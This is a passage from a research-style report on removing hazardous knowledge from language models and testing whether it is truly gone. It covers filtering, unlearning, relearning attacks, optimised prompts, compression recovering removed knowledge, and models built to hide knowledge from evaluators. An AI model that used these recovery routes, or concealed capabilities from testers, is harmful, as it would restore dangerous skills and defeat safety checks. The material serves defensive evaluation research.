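Removal had the larger effect. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained this way predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained with document filtering did about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth. The models scored around chance on two medical examinations, and one of them wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Their biology scores fell slightly, but their scores in other subjects did not.

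The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned by the end of its original training. The advantage was much smaller when Rathi and Radford tested how much further training it took to restore the missing knowledge. They continued training each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest model size, compared with RMU, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal, 3 times as many after masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

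Under every method, larger models needed less further training to recover the removed capability, measured as a share of their original training. RMU, an unlearning method, weakened faster with model size than filtering did, so the gap between filtering and unlearning grew.

Filtering also affected how well the models could learn to refuse. All of them were trained to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed then refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

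Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could release a filtered model publicly and cheaply train the missing knowledge back into a second version for approved users. They expect this retraining to remain expensive for an attacker. Both could be true if the developer has far more computing power and better data, but if the developer can reverse the filtering cheaply, at least some well-funded outsiders could do so without great expense.

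### Training against a subject from the start

Filtering removes text but does not stop the model from working things out from the text that is left. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added a second measure, using some of the removed documents as examples of what the model should be bad at. It also used medicine as the stand-in, and tested models with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters.

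They began by removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. Training on the rest went ahead as usual, except that after every 50 ordinary steps there was one step in reverse, on a selection of the most medical documents. Leaving aside the details of the algorithm that adjusts the weights, the two kinds of step are

$$\text{ordinary:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\ \text{remaining text})$$

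$$\text{reverse:}\quad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\ \text{medical text})$$

where θ is the set of weights, ℓ is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts a text) and η is the size of an ordinary step. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Subtracting it makes the model better at predicting the text, and adding it makes the model worse. The number c was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

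Glarou and Jaggi call this suppression during pretraining. It differs from training a finished model to refuse, because it acts while the model is still forming its knowledge. They measured durability as the amount of medical text, in millions of tokens, that each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Document filtering alone | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
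|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At every model size, restoring the removed capability took more than twice as much further training after DETER as after either document filtering alone or RMU. At the largest size, it took 20 times as much as after filtering alone. RMU does better than document filtering in this table but worse in Rathi and Radford's experiments because Glarou and Jaggi applied it to models already trained on filtered data.

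In the smallest model, DETER damaged answers to biology questions more than any of the other methods did. It did better relative to them in the largest model, where the loss on correct answers rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for document filtering, 1.01 for token filtering and 1.13 for RMU. Some of this improvement may come from the gentler setting that Glarou and Jaggi used for the largest model.

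Every model in the table eventually recovered the removed capability with very little further training. The largest DETER model needed 2.09 million tokens, or 0.010% of its original training. On medical questions, its lead over token filtering had disappeared by the time further training reached 0.08% of the original amount, but its lead over document filtering remained.

Document filtering lasted for 0.10 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's test, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million, but the two tests measure different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer difficult questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi measured how well it predicted medical papers. A model can get better at predicting those papers partly by learning how they are written, before it has learned much medicine. Even ratios from similar tests may not hold across studies. Rathi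 and Radford's figures imply that removing tokens lasted almost nine times as long as document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters, while Glarou and Jaggi found a ratio of about two at 1.03 billion.

One of Glarou and Jaggi's side experiments is especially relevant to certification. Training software uses running averages of past adjustments to smooth the next one, and DETER normally keeps separate averages for ordinary and reverse steps. When a 224-million-parameter model shared them, its loss (a measure of prediction error) on medical text rose about three times as much as with separate averages, and its predictions of biology collapsed. Yet it recovered after less further training than the version with separate averages, and most of the extra damage to its medical predictions vanished within the first few steps.

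In the main results too, RMU lowered the two larger models' scores on medical questions more than DETER did, but the RMU models recovered with about a tenth as much further training as the DETER models, or less. A certifier who saw only the scores from before that training would have wrongly ranked RMU above DETER.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

A model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a subject while its weights still hold something that helps it relearn the subject. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) fine-tuned a model that knew a subject until its outputs were nearly identical to those of a model that had never encountered it. When both models were then trained on the subject, the fine-tuned one learned it much faster.

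*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* proposes discarding the weights of the unlearned model and training a new model by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. If the teacher has undergone unlearning and the student starts from random weights, the student should learn only the capabilities that still appear in the teacher's outputs, and not any that remain hidden in its weights. The student trained on the same data as the original model for the same number of steps, so the method takes about as much compute as training the model a second time.

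The experiments removed Korean from a model that also knew English, and multiplication and division from one that could also add and subtract. They tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, and in each case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher. Sometimes it was almost as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The main exception was RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher had not unlearned the skill well. Enough of the skill remained in the teacher's outputs that the student relearned it quickly.

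Unlike filtering, unlearning needs only a sample of material on the unwanted subject, so nobody has to find every relevant document in the training data. That helps when a capability comes from a combination of harmless texts that no filter would flag. But it also means that the student model will be at least as capable in that subject as its teacher appears to be.

O'Brien and colleagues describe this work as a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters and no more than 500 steps of further training. A version that needs less computing power adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by distillation. Adding more noise makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more computing power. This method slowed relearning in a 2-billion-parameter model tested on the WMDP questions, but the researchers had too little data and computing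 power to restore the model's other abilities properly.

### Why small models may be a poor guide

None of these experiments involved a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. RMU is the method with results on the largest models, at 34 billion parameters and more, and it is also the easiest to undo. The more durable methods all require training a model from scratch, which is expensive, so researchers have tried them only on small models:

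| Method | Largest model in the main durability tests | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU (Li and colleagues) | 7 billion parameters | Computer security |
| Document filtering | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons |
| Token filtering | 1.8 billion | Medicine |
| DETER | 1.03 billion | Medicine |
| Distillation after unlearning | 500 million | Korean; multiplication and division |

Removal may work better in larger models. Over a wide range of model sizes, the effect of token filtering on what a model learned grew steadily with size, and DETER's advantage over filtering rose from 3-fold to 20-fold. If these trends continue, a frontier model could have far less knowledge of a removed subject than any model tested so far, and be harder to retrain on it.

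But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter inevitably misses. In their experiments, even a small rise in the rate of wrong labels made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else. For good labels, Rathi and Radford used models much more capable than the ones they were training, an option that the developer of the world's best model doesn't have.

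Medicine may also be an easier subject to remove than weapons. It has its own vocabulary and a huge literature, so a classifier has plenty of examples to learn from. Glarou and Jaggi state that their results do not establish the same trends for hazardous capabilities.

Several frontier developers have reported filtering their training data for harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed those statements and found that none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much it had removed or how it had checked the result. Durability figures exist for small research models that anyone can examine, but outsiders had little more than the developer's word that some filtering took place for the models most likely to be dangerous.

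## What can tests show about whether the knowledge is gone?

A test for removed knowledge is a surveillance instrument, and it can be wrong in two ways. It can miss knowledge that is still in the model, or it can raise a false alarm by supplying the knowledge that it then finds. Evaluators have five main kinds of test:

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Knowledge that shows in ordinary answers | Knowledge that appears only in another wording, format or language |
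| Expert elicitation | Knowledge that a skilled user could extract | Knowledge that needs a prompt nobody tried |
| Further training, then retesting | Knowledge in the weights that prompts do not reach | Facts hidden separately from one another; skills |
| Examination of internal activations | Traces of the subject inside the network | Knowledge in the weights that the activations do not show |
| Trials with people | Practical help to users | Small effects, and help that only more skilled users could get |

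### Questions and prompts

Direct questions are easy to ask, but the result depends on their wording. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts and then applied unlearning. Some of the models seemed to have lost the facts when the test used the same wording as the unlearning. On reworded questions, these models still assigned the right answers much higher probability than if they had never learned the facts. The average gap in log probability was 2.82, which corresponds to a ratio of about 17.

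*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a similar problem with a 3-billion-parameter model, which seemed to have forgotten the target knowledge when tested on a narrow set of questions but showed much less forgetting on a broader set. Testing in other languages can also expose remaining knowledge. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others.

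Adding questions helps, but no finite list can prove that the knowledge is gone. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) proved this for simple networks in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*. For any finite list of test inputs, they can construct a network that passes every test but keeps the forbidden skill in a gap between two of the inputs. The proof also covers testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. In one example, a skill appeared to be gone on all 40,401 evenly spaced inputs and 300 random ones, but a program that analysed the network's equations found it intact in a strip 0.0006 wide.

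The proof does not cover testers who choose their questions at random. An ordinary user would rarely find such a small gap by chance, but an attacker would look for one. Uddin and colleagues could prove removal over a whole region of inputs by analysing the equations directly, but only for small networks and for skills with an exact definition, which "help with a biological weapon" does not have.

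Expert elicitation is a more demanding test, because a person can follow up on a partial answer and change approach. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) point to a case where hand-written attacks extracted harmful information from a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, even though RMU had resisted many automated attacks. A failed elicitation attempt is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone unless the evaluators report who tried, for how long and with what methods. Frontier models also often recognise that they are being tested, which makes a failed attempt less convincing.

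### Teaching some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger wanted to know whether unlearning removes information from the weights or only makes it harder to reach. Their definition of removal uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here U(θ) denotes the model's weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer to a question, such as 1948 for the year WHO was founded. If the model has truly lost that fact, its weights should be the same, apart from chance differences, as if WHO had been founded in 1949.

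Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger devised a test. They divided a set of facts into five parts of 157 questions each and applied unlearning to all of them. They then trained the model on four parts and tested it on the fifth. They chose facts that gave little help in guessing one another, such as the years of separate historical events. The main experiments used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and this measure:

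$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the fifth part, after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the fifth part, after the same training}}$$

The recovery rate for facts the model had learned in its original training was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, including RMU, at settings that preserved the model's other abilities.

The training supplied 628 answers, but not the 157 in the final part. It could teach the model the question format or undo a general tendency to answer wrongly, but it could not teach the year of an event it never mentioned. If the model then gave the right year far more often than chance, the information must already have been in its weights.

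This argument fails if the facts are related. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names and ran the same training on a model that had never seen any of them. The model scored at most 31.2% on the birthdays it wasn't taught, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

That check used invented facts, whereas the 88% figure comes from real ones, which are harder to keep independent. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays and then removed them, the recovery rate was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is more superficial than knowledge from the original training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found a similar difference in models that handle images as well as text, which forgot fine-tuned knowledge faster. Evaluators can therefore overestimate an unlearning method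 if they test it on made-up facts they added to the model.

Newer methods do better on this test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used questions about computer security, on which the original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, but training on the other questions brought it back to 54.6%. The most durable combination of methods lowered the score to 25.9%, and the same training raised it only to 31.6%.

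A model may also fail to relearn the removed knowledge because unlearning has damaged the model generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models that seemed to resist further training had lost their general abilities. That does not explain Xiao and colleagues' best result, because the model's general knowledge score stayed within half a point of the original.

A working model that passes the test may still hold the knowledge. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss this knowledge if a model stores each hidden fact in a separate place, since uncovering some facts would not uncover the rest. The test is also unsuited to skills such as writing computer code or planning a laboratory procedure, which are hard to divide into independent parts.

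### Did the knowledge survive, or did the test teach it?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that some tests put the knowledge back into the model. Three of the co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

One of their experiments tested the model Phi-1.5 on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these people. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions still made it significantly better at answering others. The training questions must have contained patterns that helped it guess, since it had no earlier knowledge to recover.

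A prompt can also carry information. Earlier researchers had used a program to search for a string of 100 tokens which, when placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information needed to specify that many answers with the amount such a string could hold:

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

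The first figure is for about 1,300 questions with four options each, and the second is for a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. The string was therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers.

That does not show that the string did contain the answers. The search used fewer than ten of the questions, so any information about the rest would have had to come from the models used in the search. In their demonstration, Feng and colleagues trained a model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used it to find a string that raised the score of an ordinary copy of the model from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string could have supplied answers, but it could also have helped the model guess, since always choosing the longest option scores 46%.

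The result also depends on the scoring method. With such a string, one model scored 53.9% when the evaluators took its most probable letter (A, B, C or D) as the answer, but only 26.3% when they judged the answer it wrote out. The string seems to have made the model better at choosing letters without enabling it to state the facts.

Feng and colleagues' criticism is strong against tests that use related questions or long optimised prompts, but weaker against the test Deeb and Roger designed to avoid teaching the answers. Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment whose result is hard to explain as teaching. After RMU, a model scored 29.9% on the WMDP biology questions. Training it on five examples from outside the removed material raised this to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Most of the knowledge had probably survived, because five examples could not supply hundreds of missing answers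 and picking the longest option would not reach 62%.

They recommend that evaluators report how much information a test could add and repeat it in several answer formats. They also suggest a stricter test of memorisation, the adversarial compression ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{length of the text}}{\text{length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it}}$$

If a 10-token prompt makes a model reproduce a 40-token passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 4, and the prompt is probably too short to have contained the passage. A high ratio is good evidence that the text is in the weights, but a low ratio is inconclusive because a model can contain a fact without having memorised a particular sentence.

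### A model that never saw the material

A more direct way to settle the dispute is to train a second model in the same way but without the relevant material, then give both models the same test. If further training helps the unlearned model much more than the second one, some of the knowledge survived. If it helps both equally, they probably learned the knowledge from the further training.

Yang and Yeung built 45 such comparisons, using five training runs for each of nine small models from five families. They taught each model invented facts, some to remove later and some to keep. The comparison model got the same training without the facts to be removed.

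Their main test does not need the comparison model, which a developer will seldom have. It measures loss (prediction error) on the correct answers and calculates how far this has changed from the base model, which had not yet learned any of the facts:

$$\Delta = \text{loss of the tested model} - \text{loss of the base model}$$

Yang and Yeung calculate Δ for the removed facts and for similar facts the model was never trained on. If Δ is significantly lower for the removed facts, the model still contains some information about them. On questions set aside for a final check, the test rejected the model that contained the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the comparison model in 44.

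The comparison models also showed that Yang and Yeung's standard was flawed. It set fixed pass marks for forgetting, keeping other facts and behaviour after relearning, and the comparison model met all of them in only one of 45 cases. The standard would therefore have failed almost every model that had never seen the material. Training is also partly random, so when they trained a comparison model again, its predictions shifted, by very different amounts in different model families. Pass marks need to allow for this variation.

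The test failed on TOFU, where it rejected every unlearned model, however thorough the unlearning. The comparison model could guess many of the removed facts from the style of the remaining ones, so it predicted them far more easily than new facts about other people. The same problem may arise with hazardous knowledge that a model can work out from ordinary science.

Efficient unlearning cannot in general produce a model that matches a never-trained one. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, studied local methods, which calculate their changes only from the material to be forgotten. Suppose two models learn from the same data in a different order. They end up with slightly different weights, but the model they should match after unlearning is the same. For a simple linear model that unlearns by making its predictions of the removed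 data worse, the difference between the two sets of weights after t steps is

$$\Delta\theta_t = (I + M)^t\,\Delta\theta_0$$

where Δθ₀ is the difference at the start, I is the identity matrix and M depends on the removed data and the step size. In the directions that the removed data affect, every step multiplies the difference by more than one. If it grows by 1% a step, it is about 145 times as large after 500 steps. The two models move apart, so they cannot both stay close to the same never-trained model.

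The theorem applies to linear models, but Yu and colleagues saw similar divergence in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each model on the same four datasets, varying only the position of one dataset in the order, and then applied unlearning to that dataset. The effect of unlearning on mathematics scores differed by more than 20% between some orders. Unlearning was usually slowest when the model had learned that dataset last.

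The result does not cover methods that also use material the model should keep, as RMU does. Training a new model on filtered data also avoids the problem. But when a developer uses a local method, success on one model may not carry over to another with a different training history, so evaluators have to test the model the developer intends to release.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for the subject in a model's activations, often with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise the subject from those activations. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used probes on image classifiers that had unlearned one category of picture. In one experiment, the unlearned model never classified pictures from that category correctly, but a probe identified 92% of them.

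That figure alone doesn't show that the unlearning failed, because a probe on a model trained without the category still identified 77% of the pictures. The general features a model learns for recognising other things also help separate a new category. On another dataset, the probe did better on the never-trained model (85%) than on the original model, which had learned the category (75%). A probe result is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to one from a never-trained model. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise recommends comparing an unlearned model's internal activity with that of a retrained model.

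Probes can also miss knowledge that remains in the model. Deeb and Roger note that probes perform poorly on models treated with RMU, even though attackers can still extract the knowledge. The weights may contain information that appears in the activations only after a particular prompt or further training.

*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes examining the connections that produce the answers. Its measure compares how much each connection contributes before and after unlearning. A value near 0 means that the original pathway is still in use, and a value near 1 or above suggests that it has been dismantled. But a model can evidently keep much of the knowledge after losing much of its original pathway. The paper's own unlearning method scored 1.09 on the model Qwen-3-8B, which still answered 62% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, down from 80%.

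### Trials with people

Regulators and developers ultimately want to know whether a model would help someone cause harm. A trial can test this by randomly assigning some participants to use the model and others to use only ordinary resources, such as a search engine. Everyone attempts a safe task that requires similar skills to the dangerous one, and the organisers compare the two groups' results.

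A trial that tests a removal claim should also include a group that uses the model as it was before the removal. If that group does no better than the people without a model, the trial cannot show that the removal made a difference. The task may have been unsuitable, or the trial too small. For example, if 10% of people succeed without help and 20% succeed with a model, organisers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

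A trial can reveal help that questions about separate facts would miss, such as guidance in fixing a failed experiment. It could also catch a model that rebuilds a removed capability from harmless knowledge, the danger Barez and colleagues describe. But it cannot distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that refuses to share it. Novices may also fail to get help that a more skilled attacker could get, and the trial does not show what an open-weight model could do after further training.

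### Knowledge that returns by accident

Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) investigated why harmless training sometimes undoes unlearning. They took a model that knew about TOFU's fictitious authors and made it forget ten of them. They then trained copies of the model on two kinds of harmless question and checked whether the copies could again give the ten authors' full names.

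One set of questions asked other things about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and so contained their names. The other set asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. In one experiment, matching the form of the test questions mattered more than asking about the same authors. The first set brought back none of the missing names, even after many steps, while the second brought names back after only a few.

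The same study looked again at an earlier test on unlearned Harry Potter trivia. Training on meaningless filler text brought back about as much of the trivia as training on text about Harry Potter. Recovery rose and fell during training, so an evaluator who checked only at the end could miss the peak. Rewriting the material in many forms before unlearning made the removal more durable.

Evaluators can look for accidental recovery by training copies of the model on several kinds of harmless text and retesting them at regular intervals.

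Compression can have a similar effect. Developers and users often save memory by storing each weight in 4 bits, which means rounding it to the nearest of only 16 values. If unlearning has changed a weight only slightly, the weight may round to the same value as it would have without the unlearning.

Sadhu and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on two models and three hazardous subjects. In 32 of the 36 combinations, compression changed the score by less than 4 percentage points. The largest increase was 13 points, on computer security. They cite earlier work that found recovery of up to 83%, so the size of the effect depends on the method and the conditions.

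Sadhu and colleagues attribute the recovery to small changes that disappear in rounding, but that can only partly explain it. If every change disappeared, the compressed model would score about as well as the original. In one case the original scored 76%, the unlearned model 26% and its compressed version 31%, so most of the effect of unlearning survived. Even so, a developer who plans to release a compressed model should test that version. If the weights are open, evaluators should test common forms of compression whether or not the developer uses them, because users will compress the model themselves.

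### Testing the evaluators

For a removal claim, the positive control would be a model trained to hide knowledge that it has. This model would serve the same purpose as the older children in the smallpox scar surveys. Evaluators would have to uncover the knowledge in it before anyone relied on their failure to find that knowledge in another model.

Deeb and Roger built a model of this kind with their invented birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to suppress some of the answers, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. The model's score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but training it on some of them quickly brought its score on the others back to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2%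 after similar training, so the test could distinguish hidden knowledge from absent knowledge.

As controls, Yang and Yeung took models that knew the facts and lowered only the probability of the words in the correct answers, which left all the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 cases, these models passed every check for removal that was based on questions alone. Further training would have immediately revealed that they still had the knowledge. The 12 cases were concentrated in two model families, so the result does not give a reliable failure rate for other models, but it shows that a certifier should not rely on questions alone.

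A positive control is useful only if it resembles the model under examination. Finding birthdays in an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that an evaluator can find weapons knowledge in a frontier model. The control should be of similar size and hold comparable knowledge, which makes it expensive to build and dangerous if it leaks. A developer that already has a model with the hazardous capability could train a copy to hide that capability and use the copy as a control, provided it kept the copy secure. Different copies could hide the knowledge in different ways, and evaluators should not know which models are controls.

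Even then, success would show only that the evaluators can find knowledge hidden by methods someone has thought to try. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it is unclear how well their result carries over to knowledge that becomes hidden unintentionally.

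## How much testing is enough, and when should a certificate expire?

Suppose evaluators have shown on a positive control that they can uncover hidden knowledge. They then make 300 independent attempts to get hazardous help from another model, and every attempt fails. If each attempt had a probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1%.

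At a 1% success rate, an attacker would succeed about 100 times in 10,000 attempts, and may need to succeed only once. In 300 attempts, they would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, though they would also have to recognise the correct answer among the wrong ones.

### How far failed attempts go

Ruling out a success rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many failed attempts to elicit the capability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 95% confidence takes 299 failed attempts for a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Assessors of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used a target of one failure in 10,000 demands for its protection system. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) puts the testing needed for 99% confidence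 in that target at 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Unlike AI evaluators, nuclear engineers can assume that nobody is searching for an input that makes the system fail.

These figures count independent attempts, and evaluators often write many prompts from one template. If one prompt in such a family fails, the others probably will too. Kaur uses a standard correction:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

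where m is the number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the evaluators have the equivalent of about 88 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each a response to the last answer, has run only one trial. To repeat it, another operator would have to start again from nothing.

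The bound also applies only to the kind of prompt the evaluators tried. If attackers use other kinds, 300 failures set no upper limit on their success rate.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A model that refuses a harmful question once may still answer it if asked many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it produced only its most likely response. When it answered each question 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

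They also found a cheaper way to estimate such small probabilities. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the copy, and corrected for the difference:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{copy}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here k is the number of answers, P is the probability that the model or the copy gives answer xᵢ, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. If the copy gives a harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the model does, that answer gets a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. A developer testing a removal claim could in principle use the pre-removal model as the copy, though the estimate would be unreliable if the two models wrote very differently. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of one question, and Angell and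 colleagues found that harmless rewording could change it by several orders of magnitude.

To estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tried, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the worst ones in a sample. They estimate the probability p that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

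$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b$$

where ψₙ is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b are the fitted constants. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

That is useful for ordinary use at scale, but the experiments assumed that later prompts came from the same source as the first ones and that attackers did not adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic. It underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested. They point out that no forecasting method can predict a rare kind of prompt from common ones that carry little information about it. A certifier faces this problem when worried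 about an attack that nobody has tried.

Evaluators also need to know when to stop testing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. The classic Good–Turing estimate of that chance divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the number of tests, so 20 such kinds in 1,000 tests would give 2%. That calculation assumes a fixed number of tests, so a team that stops as soon as the figure looks good can underestimate the chance of a new failure. The new limit remains valid whenever the team stops. However, it covers the tasks that users are expected to bring, and an attacker can choose others.

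### Several teams with the same blind spot

A certifier could ask several teams to look for the capability, rather than count prompts. Suppose each team never raises a false alarm and has a 60% chance of finding the capability if it remains. The formula that gave Nigeria's probability of freedom from polio after a run of negative months also applies to a run of teams that find nothing. Starting from even odds, the probability that the capability is absent rises to 71% after one team finds nothing, 86% after two independent teams and 97.5% after four.

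The detection rate of 0.6 has to be estimated from positive controls, and a handful of controls gives only a rough estimate. If a team uncovers the knowledge in six of ten controls, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. After two clean results, the probability that the knowledge is absent would then be between 65% and 99%. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such controls but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them.

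False alarms also weaken a clean result. For example, further training meant to uncover hidden knowledge may instead teach it to the model. If a test finds the capability in 90% of models that have it and 10% of models that lack it, one clean result raises the probability that the capability is gone from 50% to 90%. If the false alarm rate is 85% instead of 10%, five clean results raise that probability to only 88%.

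Even good detection rates do not help if every team misses the same thing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that any surviving capability is in a form that none of the teams' methods can reach. Each team still has a 60% chance of finding it overall, because it has a 75% chance in the other cases. The probability of absence after n clean results is then

$$F_n = \frac{1}{1 + 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^{\,n}}$$

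| Teams that find nothing | If the teams are independent | With a 20% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 80% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 83.1% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 83.3% |

Starting from even odds that the removal worked, teams with a shared blind spot cannot raise confidence above 83.3%, however many of them report finding nothing. Even odds may also be too generous for a model that certainly had the capability before unlearning. Starting from a 10% chance, four independent teams that found nothing would raise the probability to 81%, but teams with the shared blind spot could never raise it above 36%.

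The 20% is an assumption, but people who work separately do make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same anti-missile program without discussing it. In a million tests, 23 versions were correct more than 99.9% of the time, yet on some tests eight failed together. The students mostly agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

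AI models that grade other models' answers have a similar weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The correction for families of prompts, applied to judges, gives

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

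so the nine judges were worth about two independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the figure above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time. These were ambiguous questions about language, so the numbers may not carry over to judging help with weapons.

Choosing judges from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, which favours a mixed panel. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. The 2025 study also found that more accurate models shared more errors, so using more accurate judges could make the problem worse.

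A different kind of test therefore raises confidence more than another team using the same methods. In the example, a fifth team like the first four would raise confidence from 83.1% to 83.3%. A test with a 60% chance of finding the capability, including in the form the first four could not reach, would instead raise it to 92.5%.

Unlearning experiments also show that harder or reworded tests can reveal what the usual questions miss. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), two methods scored 25.0% and 26.1% on the usual biology questions, but harder tests showed that one of them, RMU, was much more robust. Yang and Yeung used reworded questions to expose 77–87% of the models treated with methods that suppress only familiar wordings. Repeating the original questions any number of times would not have exposed them.

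The confidence required depends on how the harm from a false certificate compares with the harm from an unnecessary delay. If a false certificate does 100 times as much harm, Kaur's decision rule requires about 99% confidence. In the example, six independent teams would be enough and five would fall just short, but with the shared blind spot, no number of teams would be enough.

### The smallest amount of help that matters

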